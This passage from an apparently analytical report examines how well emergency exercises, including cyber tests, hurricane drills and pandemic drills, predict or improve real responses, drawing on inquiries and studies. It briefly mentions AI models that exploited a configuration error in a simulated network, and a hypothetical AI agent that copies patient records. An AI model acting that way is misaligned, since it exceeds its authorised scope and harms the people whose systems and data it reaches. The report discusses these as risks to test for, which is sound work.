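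Firms' assessments of their own use of intelligence about attackers were more favourable than the test results, with scores above the targets in every area. This does not contradict the test results, because a firm can know a great deal about attackers and still store passwords in a spreadsheet. But the tests are much better evidence of security, since the firm doesn't mark them itself.

The findings have little in common with Cyber Storm's, which mostly concerned secrecy, reporting and roles. Cyber Storm's organisers decide that the attack has succeeded, so nobody learns whether a firm's passwords would have stopped it. In a CBEST test, the attackers have to break in, but the firm may never need to call another company or a minister. A government that relied on only one kind of test would miss most of what the other reveals.

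### What organisers cannot test this way

Each test covers a small part of a response. RAND's callers learned how long a health department took to answer, but not whether it could have contained an outbreak. The New York drills ended after the first examination, so they could not show whether a hospital would trace the patient's contacts. Foote and colleagues also did not measure how busy each emergency department was or how many staff were on duty. In a real epidemic, dozens of patients might arrive at once, and a hospital that isolated one actor in eight minutes might run out of rooms.

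Safety limits the tests further. Testers can show that they have reached a bank's payment system, but they cannot switch it off to see how the bank recovers, because customers would lose access to their money. A hospital has to look after real patients while its staff attend to an actor. Organisers therefore stop at the point where a real crisis would begin to do harm, and do not test the response to that harm.

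Threat-led tests also need skilled people, who are expensive, and permission, because breaking into a computer without it is generally a crime. Somebody inside the organization therefore always knows about the test. The need for permission may also affect who takes part. In 2016, 49 of the 50 invited hospitals agreed, so the results cover nearly all of those invited. In 2026, nobody knew how many facilities had been invited, and those that volunteered may have been more confident than the rest.

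Unannounced tests are mostly unsuitable for ministers. Officials could check that a minister answers her phone at three in the morning, but they could not responsibly let her believe for six hours that the country was under attack, because she might warn the public or retaliate. A tabletop exercise is still the practical way to test decisions at that level.

Most of these tests also examine one organisation at a time, though an attack on a shared supplier could stop many at once. Regulators have tried to cover that risk with stress tests, in which firms work through an imagined disruption. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that the Bank of England and its supervisory arm warned firms that some payment services may have no substitute if they fail. That finding is useful, but a stress test is closer to a tabletop exercise than to an attack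 on live systems.

### Whether regulators have added AI-driven attackers

By July 2026, regulators were discussing AI-driven attackers for these tests but had not clearly required them. The 2025 CBEST summary mentions that highly capable attackers use AI but does not report that testers used it in any of the 13 tests. The trade body UK Finance (2026) wrote in July that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a similar programme for a wider range of firms. The scenarios would emphasise attacks on several firms at once and less time to respond.

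European authorities were at a similar stage. The European Systemic Risk Board undertook only to "consider the need" to reflect the new threat in testing frameworks (*Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*, 2026). Buch wrote to the heads of large banks as chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). She suggested exercises with fast, high-volume attacks and asked for action plans by 31 October 2026, but did not mention threat-led tests.

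Some of this caution is sensible. AISI's models exploited a configuration error in a simulated network, and an AI agent that did the same in a bank's live network could reach a system that nobody had agreed to test. European testers may also lack access to the strongest models. ActuIA notes that DORA does not guarantee this access, and the European Systemic Risk Board notes that the leading developers are outside the EU.

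Banks could avoid much of the danger of live tests by running an AI attacker on a copy of their network while testing their staff on the real one. The European Systemic Risk Board says that AI can now turn a newly found software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, which used to take experts days or weeks. A bank could compare that with how long it took to install its last ten urgent patches, which it can look up in its records without running a test.

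Regulators could also test many firms together at little risk. They could raise a harmless alarm at 20 consenting banks at the same minute on a Saturday night and time how long each took to reach their shared supplier. The supplier's helpdesk might cope with calls from one bank but not from all 20 at once.

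## Exercises compared with the real crises that followed

The most direct way to check an exercise's results is to compare them with a real emergency of the kind it rehearsed. Inquiries have closely examined a few such cases, including a hurricane exercise held before Hurricane Katrina and three disease exercises held before COVID-19.

A bad response can follow an exercise for three reasons. The organisers may find a weakness that nobody fixes, an attempted fix may fail, or the scenario may leave out the feature that decides how the real crisis goes. In the first case, the exercise forecast the crisis well and the fault lies in the follow-up. In the third, a government could have fixed every weakness the exercise found and still been badly prepared.

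The governments also had very different amounts of time to act.

| Exercise | Date | Crisis | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | July 2004 | Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | 13 months |
| Alice | February 2016 | COVID-19, from December 2019 | 46 months |
| Cygnus | October 2016 | COVID-19 | 38 months |
| Crimson Contagion | August 2019 | COVID-19 | 4 months |

### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

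In 1998 Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. Much of the city is below sea level, and Louisiana's emergency planners began asking for money to plan for a direct hit. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, describes how FEMA paid in 2004, on condition that the planners spend the money by the end of September. They had six weeks, so they reversed the usual order, holding an exercise first and using it to write the plan.

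More than 300 people took part in the exercise over eight days in July. The scenario was a slow-moving hurricane that flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left at least 200,000 needing evacuation after landfall. Two weeks after the exercise, the contractor had a 120-page draft plan.

The planners already knew that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport, so the plan depended on buses. They planned to hold another workshop in September 2004 but postponed it because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. FEMA eventually committed more than $1.5 million to the project. When planners met to discuss transport in July 2005, they judged that planning for moving people was less than 10 per cent done. New Orleans had reserved buses but had too few qualified drivers.

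The workshop's timeline called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before landfall. The contractor delivered the draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina arrived. The buses should have been in place by about then, but no level of government had arranged them.

Even 600 buses might have been too few. After being told to expect 75,000 evacuees a day, a FEMA official at the workshop asked for 5,000 buses. At 50 people per bus, each of the 600 would have had to make two or three trips a day through a flooded region.

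The missing buses, a problem nobody had fixed before Katrina, also undermined one of the exercise's better ideas. The draft plan called for rescuers to take people to the nearest dry ground and for others to drive them from there to temporary medical sites. During Katrina, rescuers saved thousands of people this way, and staff set up two of the three planned sites. But many of those rescued spent days on dry ground without food or water because nobody came to drive them further.

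To save money, the organisers had cut six of the 14 planned topics, including evacuation before landfall. FEMA officials explained that others had already studied evacuation, while hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath. This was a reasonable use of a small budget, but anyone who cannot leave before a storm may need rescuing after it. By leaving out evacuation, the exercise treated the number of people to rescue as fixed, when better planning could have reduced it.

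*Hurricane Pam Exercise* claims that the exercise also did not anticipate levee failures. But according to *A Failure of Initiative*, the House of Representatives' report, the exercise was held because of the known danger that a severe hurricane would overtop or breach the levees. In either case, the players had rehearsed for a flooded city, so a mistake about how the water got in would have mattered much less to the rescue than the lack of buses.

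The projected death toll was a poor forecast, since Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people. The House Select Committee credited accurate weather forecasts with preventing more deaths. As with Dark Winter, the exercise was much more useful for the practical problems it exposed than for the number of deaths in its scenario.

People also credit the Hurricane Pam exercise with improving the response to Katrina. In the early hours of 28 August, the day before landfall, staff at the federal coordination centre searched the draft plan and found several federal tasks that nobody had begun. Eric Tolbert, who had been FEMA's head of response, said the response would have gone even worse without the exercise. The contractor's president agreed, though she had an interest in saying so. The Senate committee also found in its full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, that officials had used ideas from the unfinished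 drafts with some success. The search of the draft plan is fairly strong evidence that the exercise helped, because it shows what the staff learned and when, although nobody can know how the response would have gone without it.

### Alice, Cygnus and COVID-19

Britain's Exercise Alice simulated a coronavirus outbreak almost four years before COVID-19. England's chief medical officer had asked for it because she was worried about MERS. Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a one-day tabletop exercise in which three travellers fall ill after returning from Saudi Arabia. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

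The 32 participants spent much of the day discussing whether to restrict people's movements. Some preferred to ask contacts to isolate at home. Others considered holding them in hotels, as South Korea had done, but doubted that the government had the legal power to do so. They did not settle the question. The report lists 12 actions, including a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation, a procedure for expanding laboratory testing, and a briefing paper on South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, in which the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people.

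All 21 participants who returned a feedback form agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim. But in the exercise report's list of actions, the column for who would do each one is blank. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that the health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Officials at least partly carried out some of them, but did not finish the briefing paper or the quarantine plan.

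One official could probably have written the briefing paper in a few weeks. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had better understood how Asian countries responded. This is the clearest British example of a weakness that an exercise found and the government did not fix.

Still, finishing all 12 actions would not have prepared Britain for COVID-19, because the outbreak in Exercise Alice was so small. It had 13 contacts for every case. At that rate, 5,000 new cases in a day would mean tracing 65,000 people. Public Health England used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases, and its former chief executive told the Inquiry that the agency had never planned for mass testing or contact tracing.

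An earlier British fix had the same limit. In March 2015 an exercise showed that hospitals could cope with one Ebola patient but would struggle with several. Officials soon set up a programme for dangerous infections, which led to four centres with two beds each for airborne diseases. Hallett calls the programme a notable success in preparing for small outbreaks. It did what its designers intended, but eight beds made almost no difference in a pandemic.

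More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017). They rehearsed the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Public Health England concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The health service, social care and the services that handle deaths lacked the capacity to expand.

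Exercise Cygnus was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, too late to rehearse stopping the virus early. In a statement to parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020), the government acknowledged that Cygnus was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or how to prevent widespread transmission. Hallett found that no exercise in any of the four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdowns. The exercises therefore did not cover what turned out to be the main decisions of 2020.

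When ministers discussed Exercise Cygnus in February 2017, they agreed that the government should look at "more radical measures" to control transmission and consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home. They also wanted plans for pandemics with different characteristics. In March the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but its work plan omitted all three subjects.

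The board had useful work to do on social care, excess deaths and emergency legislation. Its members were supposed to finish by early 2018, but ministers later planned another year of work. The board then did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020, when the virus was already spreading. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him "that essentially everything was in hand". The board therefore did not fix the problem, and it may have made matters worse by persuading a minister that he need not ask further questions.

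In the October 2020 statement, the government said it had accepted all 22 Cygnus recommendations and acted on each. This is hard to reconcile with Hallett's conclusion that officials often forgot recommendations or did not act on them, unless "acted on" includes starting work without finishing it. One documented follow-up was another exercise. According to Public Health England, health officials held Exercise Pica in September 2018 to cover general practice and other primary care, which Cygnus had left out. Pica filled a gap in the rehearsals, but Hallett criticises the governments for concentrating more on exercises and reports than on carrying out their recommendations.

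Many organisations had no chance to act on the exercises' findings. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in their areas, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another body went to court, and did not learn about Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the quarantine question would have changed local planning.

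### Exercise Pegasus

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that each government publish its findings within three months and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

Britain held Exercise Pegasus in 2025, nine years after Cygnus. If Britain had held an exercise every three years, Pegasus would have been the third since Cygnus instead of the first. The June 2025 update from the UK Government (2025) covers the recommendations to hold regular exercises and publish the findings, but marks neither as closed.

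Pegasus shows that the government accepts that it needs to rehearse nationally for a pandemic again. That is a modest lesson, since Britain had held plenty of exercises before COVID-19. On the Inquiry's timetable, an exercise in 2025 should have produced public findings by March 2026 and an action plan by June 2026. Those documents would be better evidence of learning than the exercise itself, especially if they named who was responsible for each action. An outsider could then check in 2027 whether, for example, local authorities had received a quarantine plan and tried it out.

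### Crimson Contagion and the American response

The US health department, HHS, held Crimson Contagion, a four-day functional exercise, in August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, according to HuffPost, tourists spread a new influenza virus from China, and the authorities declare a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak. Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, a repost of a New York Times article, gives the expected toll as 110 million Americans ill and 586,000 dead.

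HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) identifies three main gaps:

- HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no means of giving tasks to other departments.
- It had too little money and would need more than $10 billion as soon as somebody identified the virus.
- The country could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and could not expect to import them while every other country was trying to do the same.

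The shortage of supplies, like the shortage of vaccine in Dark Winter, could have been discovered without an exercise. The players' confusion is better evidence of how people would behave. States did not know how to ask the federal government for supplies or why it had refused some of their requests. HHS and FEMA used different information systems and sent separate briefings to the White House. Participants were unsure why some states closed schools before others.

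The head of preparedness at HHS signed the report's covering letter on 9 December 2019, and HHS dated the report January 2020. The New York Times found, according to HuffPost, that the administration had taken little action on many of the lessons. That criticism is fair for some of them. Officials could have agreed on one briefing for the White House or sent every state a page explaining how to request supplies, but nobody could have built a mask industry in four months.

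One of the exercise's findings was too pessimistic. HHS had warned that money from FEMA's disaster fund would probably not be available, because the Stafford Act, the law on disasters, does not define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster. But in March 2020 the president declared an emergency under that law, and later approved disaster declarations for every state. The declarations show that a president can sometimes remove an obstacle that officials in an exercise treat as fixed. FEMA also took over coordination of the response from HHS during the crisis, which supports the exercise's finding about unclear authority.

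The choice of influenza also limited what the exercise could test. Most participating states were unsure how the government would distribute vaccine it had stockpiled before the pandemic, but there was no such vaccine against a new coronavirus.

### How much hindsight explains

These comparisons are easier to make in hindsight. Alice and Cygnus alone produced 34 actions and lessons, and officials had to choose among them without knowing which crisis would come. If they had focused only on MERS and an influenza pandemic had arrived in 2020, an inquiry might have criticised them for neglecting the lessons from Cygnus.

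A fairer test is whether people thought a finding important before the crisis. The need for buses passes easily, because planners had discussed it for years and recorded how many they wanted. Quarantine passes too. The Alice report calls it by far the most controversial topic of the day, and Exercise Shipshape had pointed to contact tracing and quarantine as early as 2003, after the SARS epidemic. That December, an exercise in Northern Ireland found that preventing the initial spread of a virus needed more discussion. Compulsory lockdown is a harder case, because ministers had talked about encouraging people to stay at home, which is very different from ordering a whole country to do so.

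A neglected fix also might not have worked. Hallett contrasts Britain with South Korea and Taiwan, which expanded testing quickly and isolated contacts. Their success makes it more plausible that better preparation would have helped Britain. But building similar capacity would have been much more expensive than writing a briefing paper on South Korea. Both countries had built their systems after real outbreaks, which probably persuaded people to pay for laboratories and accept quarantine more readily than a one-day tabletop exercise could have.

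Inquiries also mostly study disasters, which makes ignored warnings look more decisive than they may be. If governments left nine in ten exercise findings unfixed, and fixing them made no difference, nine in ten disasters would still follow an unfixed finding. The inquiries into those disasters could all truthfully report that officials had ignored a warning. To learn whether the fixes matter, researchers would also have to count how often officials had ignored warnings before emergencies that went well.

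The details of a case can partly make up for the missing comparison. Rescued people waited for days because no vehicles came, and the planners had said in advance that they would need vehicles. That connection does not depend on how many other warnings governments have ignored. The link between the failure to write Alice's quarantine plan and the number of deaths from COVID-19 is much less direct, because many other decisions came in between.

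### Comparing AI tabletops with AI incidents

Researchers can make the same comparison for AI-enabled crises without waiting for a national disaster, because they can check the findings of a tabletop exercise against smaller incidents. They would need to know when each incident began, when the government learned of it, when investigators identified the cause, and when it was contained.

Suppose an AI agent starts copying patient records on 1 June. The hospital's software supplier notices on 10 June but does not tell the ministry until 1 July. Investigators trace the activity to the agent on 5 July, and its developer shuts it down the next day. The incident lasts 35 days, and the ministry could have influenced only the last five. Better attribution, which players in RAND's tabletop exercises repeatedly asked for, might have saved most of the four days between 1 and 5 July. A rule requiring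 suppliers to report within a day would have saved 20 days.

Organisers usually begin an AI tabletop by telling the players that something has gone wrong, which removes the delay that matters most in this example. If real incidents have similar delays, the tabletops will have missed the decisive feature, much as Cygnus did by starting in the seventh week. Organisers could test for such a delay by giving the first report to a supplier's helpdesk instead of the ministry and timing how long it takes to reach an official.

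Governments can also draw the wrong lesson from small incidents. After the mild influenza pandemic of 2009, a review called Britain's response "proportionate and effective" but warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Hallett concludes that the experience gave British governments a false sense of security. In Cygnus, seven years later, participants relied on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. A government that contains a minor AI incident could make the same mistake unless it also works out what would have happened if the agent had been faster, or had reached 40 hospitals instead of one. Planners asked a similar question after Hurricane Georges missed New Orleans, when they considered what would have happened if it had not turned.

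## Studies of whether exercises improve response

Hurricane Pam and the British pandemic exercises show what happened after an exercise, but not what would have happened without it. To estimate that, researchers have to compare people who took part in an exercise with similar people who did not, or test the same people before and after. The Swedish researcher Eric Carlström and his co-authors call it a "widespread assumption" that exercises make people better at managing emergencies. As far as they know, Perry was the first to examine the effects on professional emergency staff, in 2004, and he found rather limited benefits.

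### Confidence, knowledge and performance

Researchers most often ask participants how prepared they feel. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes a tabletop exercise after which more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but an exercise that shows a plan doesn't work should leave honest participants less confident. Higher confidence could therefore mean that the exercise trained people well or that it was too easy to reveal problems.

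Tests of knowledge are better evidence because people can get the answers wrong. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies* describes a study in which Syahirul Alim and colleagues tested participants before and after training, observed their skills with a checklist and interviewed them. The researchers concluded that the programme improved preparedness. But such a design needs a comparison group. Suppose scores rise from 60 to 80 per cent after an exercise, while colleagues who only read the plan improve from 60 to 75. Only five points of the 20-point gain would then be due to the exercise.

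In *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers*, Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) reviewed simulations that create time pressure without the cost and disruption of a live drill. They found many of the same learning benefits as in full-scale exercises. Hospitals could reasonably use such simulations more often, but similar learning does not guarantee a similar response in an emergency.

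Performance in a later exercise is closer to what a government wants to know, but players can improve just by getting used to exercises. Researchers could largely avoid this problem by giving an exercise to some hospitals and not others, then testing all of them with unannounced drills like those in New York.

Few studies examine how people respond to a real emergency after an exercise. In 2017 Skryabina and others published *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject. A newer review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, took 86 studies from it and found 353 other records. It kept only 15 studies, and its subject was how to run exercises well, not whether they work. One of the 15 drew lessons from 31 American tabletop exercises, using sources such as after-action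 reports and participants' self-evaluations.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, cite the 2017 review's conclusion that evidence of immediate benefits is growing but evidence about real major incidents is limited. They name three earlier studies that discuss how exercises affected a real response, and say that these lack rigour.

Official documents in Europe also rarely include evidence from real events. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* maps 21 pieces of evidence on exercises and learning. Seven included evidence from a completed exercise and one from a real event.

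Few studies test whether exercises improve response, partly because mass-casualty attacks are rare, as CREST's *Terrorism-Related Simulations* points out, so researchers have few chances to study them. The shortage is therefore not a sign that exercises fail.

### What health staff said after the Manchester Arena attack

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena as a crowd of 14,000 was leaving a concert. Another 116 needed medical treatment. Two months earlier, the region's health services had held two exercises on mass casualties, which gave Skryabina and colleagues an unusual chance to study the effect of exercises on a real response.

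Exercise Elsa, on 22 March, was a tabletop exercise with 108 participants, mainly commanders, and about 400 imaginary casualties. Exercise Socrates, a week later, was an operations-based exercise about a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport. Ambulance services had to distribute 187 simulated casualties among hospitals, which received the details in real time and planned their care. Both exercises used a new plan that fixed in advance how many patients each hospital would take, so that ambulance controllers would not have to phone hospitals to find beds.

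Between August and December 2017, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded to that year's attacks. Of the 86 who replied, 79 had responded to the Arena bombing. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise, nearly all of them in Elsa, Socrates or both. The table gives average ratings, where higher is better, and the share of staff who said their main role was clear.

| Staff's own judgement | Exercised (36) | Did not exercise (50) |
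|---|---|---|
| How well training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Effectiveness of their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Main role was clear | 92% | 90% |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Their organisation's external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. It is fairly large, at about 0.7 standard deviations, and unlikely to be due to chance even though the researchers compared 18 such judgements. Staff who had taken part in exercises felt better trained, but they did not clearly rate their own response higher.

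The survey was too small to rule out a real benefit. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true difference in how staff rated their own response could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 points in favour of those who had not taken part in an exercise to 0.5 points in favour of those who had. The comparison may also underestimate the effect, because any benefit to the whole hospital would also have reached staff who missed the exercises. They worked under the plan that the exercises had tested, next to colleagues who had practised it. One consultant recalled colleagues saying they were glad he or she had been there.

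The interviews with 21 of the Manchester responders are more persuasive because some describe specific decisions. One responder had learned in an exercise to keep operating theatres free for patients with head injuries, and said "I behaved differently that night". A hospital treated injured parents and children together, which nobody there had considered before the exercise. Others had sorted out problems with the supply of blood. Another said that without Socrates, managers would not have had the confidence to use the new distribution plan, which was still being developed.

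Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, the operations-based exercise, 24 said it made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the tabletop. This fits the idea that carrying out a task teaches more than discussing it, but Elsa was mainly for commanders, and most respondents had hands-on roles.

Skryabina and colleagues relied on what staff said about themselves, so their results are not objective and it is debatable whether they are strong, although the researchers call them "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. People who valued the exercises may also have been more likely to reply. Three of the five researchers worked for the department of Public Health England that handled emergency response when the exercises took place, though they did not help to deliver them. An objective study could have compared, for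 example, how long patients waited for a scan at hospitals that had and had not practised.

### What the public inquiry found

The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders, judged the emergency services much more harshly, finding that their response was "far below the standard it should have been" (quoted in Jacques, 2022, *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*). The failures included sending too few paramedics into the City Room, the foyer where the bomb exploded.

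A single police inspector, the force duty officer, was in charge of the early response. People struggled to reach him by telephone, and he did not tell the other emergency services about an important decision because he feared they would keep their staff out of the City Room. He told the inquiry he had not been overwhelmed. Saunders disagreed and concluded that the inspector "simply had too much to do", according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*.

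Exercise Winchester Accord had exposed this weakness a year earlier, in May 2016. It staged a mock terrorist attack at Manchester's Trafford Centre, and the force duty officer was overwhelmed in the early stages. Saunders called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a better response. Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing* reports his finding that by 2017 the police were well aware of the problem and had not taken adequate steps to fix it. The force had also failed to make the emergency services' shared principles for working together part of officers' normal practice. Greater Manchester Police acknowledged in its *Statement in response to Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume Two Report* (2022) that it had not acted on what it learned from earlier exercises.

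### How exercises could help the hospitals and not the police

The survey and the inquiry mostly cover different people. Of the 86 survey respondents, 64 worked for hospital trusts, five for ambulance services and none for the police or fire service. A surgeon could truthfully say that an exercise improved her work in the operating theatre without knowing that her patient should have reached hospital half an hour sooner.

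The exercises also called for different kinds of change. A doctor who learns in Exercise Socrates to leave theatre space for head injuries can do so the next time without asking anyone. If a force duty officer is overwhelmed in Winchester Accord, the force has to change the job, find the staff and train them before he can hand over half his tasks. Skryabina and colleagues similarly saw clear evidence that individuals had changed their own practice, but much less evidence that organisations had re-examined their underlying assumptions and policies.

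This explanation is incomplete. Ambulance services took part in Socrates, yet the inquiry criticised the number of paramedics in the City Room. The hospitals' new distribution plan also changed a whole system, which shows that organisations can sometimes act on an exercise within weeks. The hospitals already had a draft plan and wanted evidence that it would work, whereas the police had no ready solution to the problem raised by Winchester Accord.

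Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* calls the night of the attack a "complete failure in multi-agency working". It says the services now have a dedicated radio channel, and that a liaison officer works alongside the force duty officer. Both measures seem fairly simple, and it is hard to see why they were not in place before the attack.

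Winchester Accord had good predictive validity in one respect, since the same role came under the same strain a year later, but it apparently did little to improve the response. Socrates seems to have improved the response, though nobody could have used it to forecast what would go wrong at the scene. Studies of whether exercises improve performance therefore don't necessarily test whether exercise results predict it, and governments need both kinds of study.

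### How quickly gains fade

The Socrates exercise took place 54 days before the bombing, and responders repeatedly said that it was fresh in their minds. One responder panicked for a couple of minutes, found the card listing the tasks for their role, and then "fell into training mode". That responder could not say whether this would have happened six months after the exercise.

None of these studies measured how fast the benefits disappear. Skryabina and colleagues say that evidence on how well health staff retain skills from exercises is scarce, and they could not estimate the long-term effect of the two exercises they studied. Different benefits probably last for different lengths of time. A nurse may forget her role within months, but a hospital that has reorganised its blood supply keeps the new arrangement until somebody changes it.

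The Manchester attack came just 54 days after an exercise, which was very favourable timing. NHS England requires hospitals to hold a major live exercise only once every three years. If a hospital does the minimum and an attack comes on a random day, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the latest exercise was that recent (54/1,095 ≈ 0.05). On average, it will have been 18 months earlier. The Manchester results are therefore closer to the best that can be expected from three-yearly exercises than to the typical result.

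### Preparedness ratings and deaths from COVID-19

COVID-19 let researchers study nearly every country at once. Two systems rated national preparedness before the pandemic. The Global Health Security Index scores countries from 0 to 100 using public information, and the Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary assessment developed by the World Health Organization. Exercises are only one component of the index, but its record during the pandemic is a useful test of whether anyone can measure readiness in advance.

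*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that in the first half of 2020, countries with higher ratings tended to have somewhat more deaths per million people. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found the same pattern early on in the larger EU countries and Britain, with a correlation of 0.52 between the index and death rates. By July 2021 the correlation was −0.55, meaning that better-rated countries tended to have lower death rates. A test of the index at a single date could therefore have supported either conclusion, depending on the date chosen.

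Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues compared 177 countries more carefully in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022). For the period up to September 2021, they estimated infections per person and the share of infected people who died, then adjusted both for conditions that governments mostly cannot control, such as age, season and altitude. Neither rating system, nor any of its components, was meaningfully associated with either outcome.

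Higher trust between people was associated with fewer infections. If the association were causal, raising that trust to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections by about 40 per cent. But causation is far from certain, because trusting societies also tend to have less corruption and inequality.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a different result for 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, because many countries with weak health systems missed most of their COVID-19 deaths. They also allowed for age, since better-prepared countries tend to have older populations. For each country they calculated:

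mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the number of people in age group i and uᵢ is the COVID-19 death rate for that age group in the United States. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice as many deaths as it would have had at the US rates for each age group.

Countries that scored higher on the index had slightly higher excess mortality before adjustment for age, but tended to have lower excess mortality after it (correlation −0.39). With income also taken into account, a score 20 points higher was associated with a mortality ratio about 0.84 lower on average, a large difference given the worldwide average of 1.79.

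But the link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their excess death estimates, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. For countries with low scores, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. The researchers reasonably prefer IHME's figures because the other two sets follow reported deaths more closely, and poorly prepared countries report too few. In Zambia, for example, one study found ten times as many deaths as the official count. However, all three organisations must model deaths where records are missing. If IHME's model assumes more deaths in countries with weak health systems, it could create part of the link they found. Three of the eight authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

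Both teams used IHME's estimates, so the choice of data does not explain why they disagreed. They may have disagreed because Bollyky and colleagues analysed infections and the fatality rate separately. Deaths per person are the product of the two, so preparedness could have a small, hard-to-detect effect on each and a larger combined effect on deaths.

### Why these comparisons do not isolate exercises

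"Exercising response plans" is one of 37 indicators in the index. Ledesma and colleagues tested it separately and found no significant link with mortality. After adjusting for income, a score five points higher on this indicator was associated with a mortality ratio 0.11 lower, but the plausible range ran from 0.29 lower to 0.06 higher. The estimated difference for emergency planning was smaller, at 0.07, but more precise and just significant. These results are compatible with exercises mattering more than plans or not at all.

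Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, because countries that hold exercises may also have better laboratories, more money and more capable officials, and the researchers tested each indicator without adjusting for the others. The index relies on public documents, so it may miss secret exercises. It also does not distinguish good exercises from poor ones, so a country could earn credit for an exercise like Cygnus, which did not rehearse mass testing or lockdowns.

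These ratings exist to show governments where they have gaps, and Bollyky and colleagues point out that nobody designed them to predict the outcome of a pandemic. This is a fair defence of the people who compile the ratings, but it does not justify a minister citing a high rating as proof that the country is ready.

### A study that would settle more

Researchers could learn more from a randomised trial of a task that hospitals would need in many crises, such as prescribing medicine without electronic records. They could recruit 240 hospitals with few staff in common and assign them at random to three groups of 80:

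- The first group receives a written plan.
- The second receives the plan and an operations-based exercise.
- The third receives both, and someone whose job is to complete the corrective actions within three months.

The first group would get its exercise a year later, so no hospital would miss out permanently. Comparing the first two groups would show what the exercise adds to the plan, and comparing the second and third would show how much depends on follow-up, which the police neglected after Winchester Accord.

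The main outcome would be an unannounced test on an ordinary shift. An evaluator who does not know the hospital's group would bring in a mock patient, tell the staff that the records system is unavailable for this patient, and time how long a correct paper prescription takes to reach the pharmacy. If 60 per cent of hospitals with only a plan passed within the time limit, 80 hospitals per group would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 80 per cent. The NATO trial of an AI agent had only six teams in total. The researchers could test half of each group after three months and the other half after a year to estimate how quickly the benefit fades, though these smaller comparisons would be less precise.

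The researchers should also record every real failure of a hospital's records system that year, whatever the cause. If one hospital in ten had a serious failure, there would be about eight such hospitals per group, too few to compare the groups reliably. But the researchers could combine all 24 hospitals and check whether those that had passed the test kept their patients' treatment going better than those that had failed it. This would measure the test's predictive validity directly, though on a small sample.
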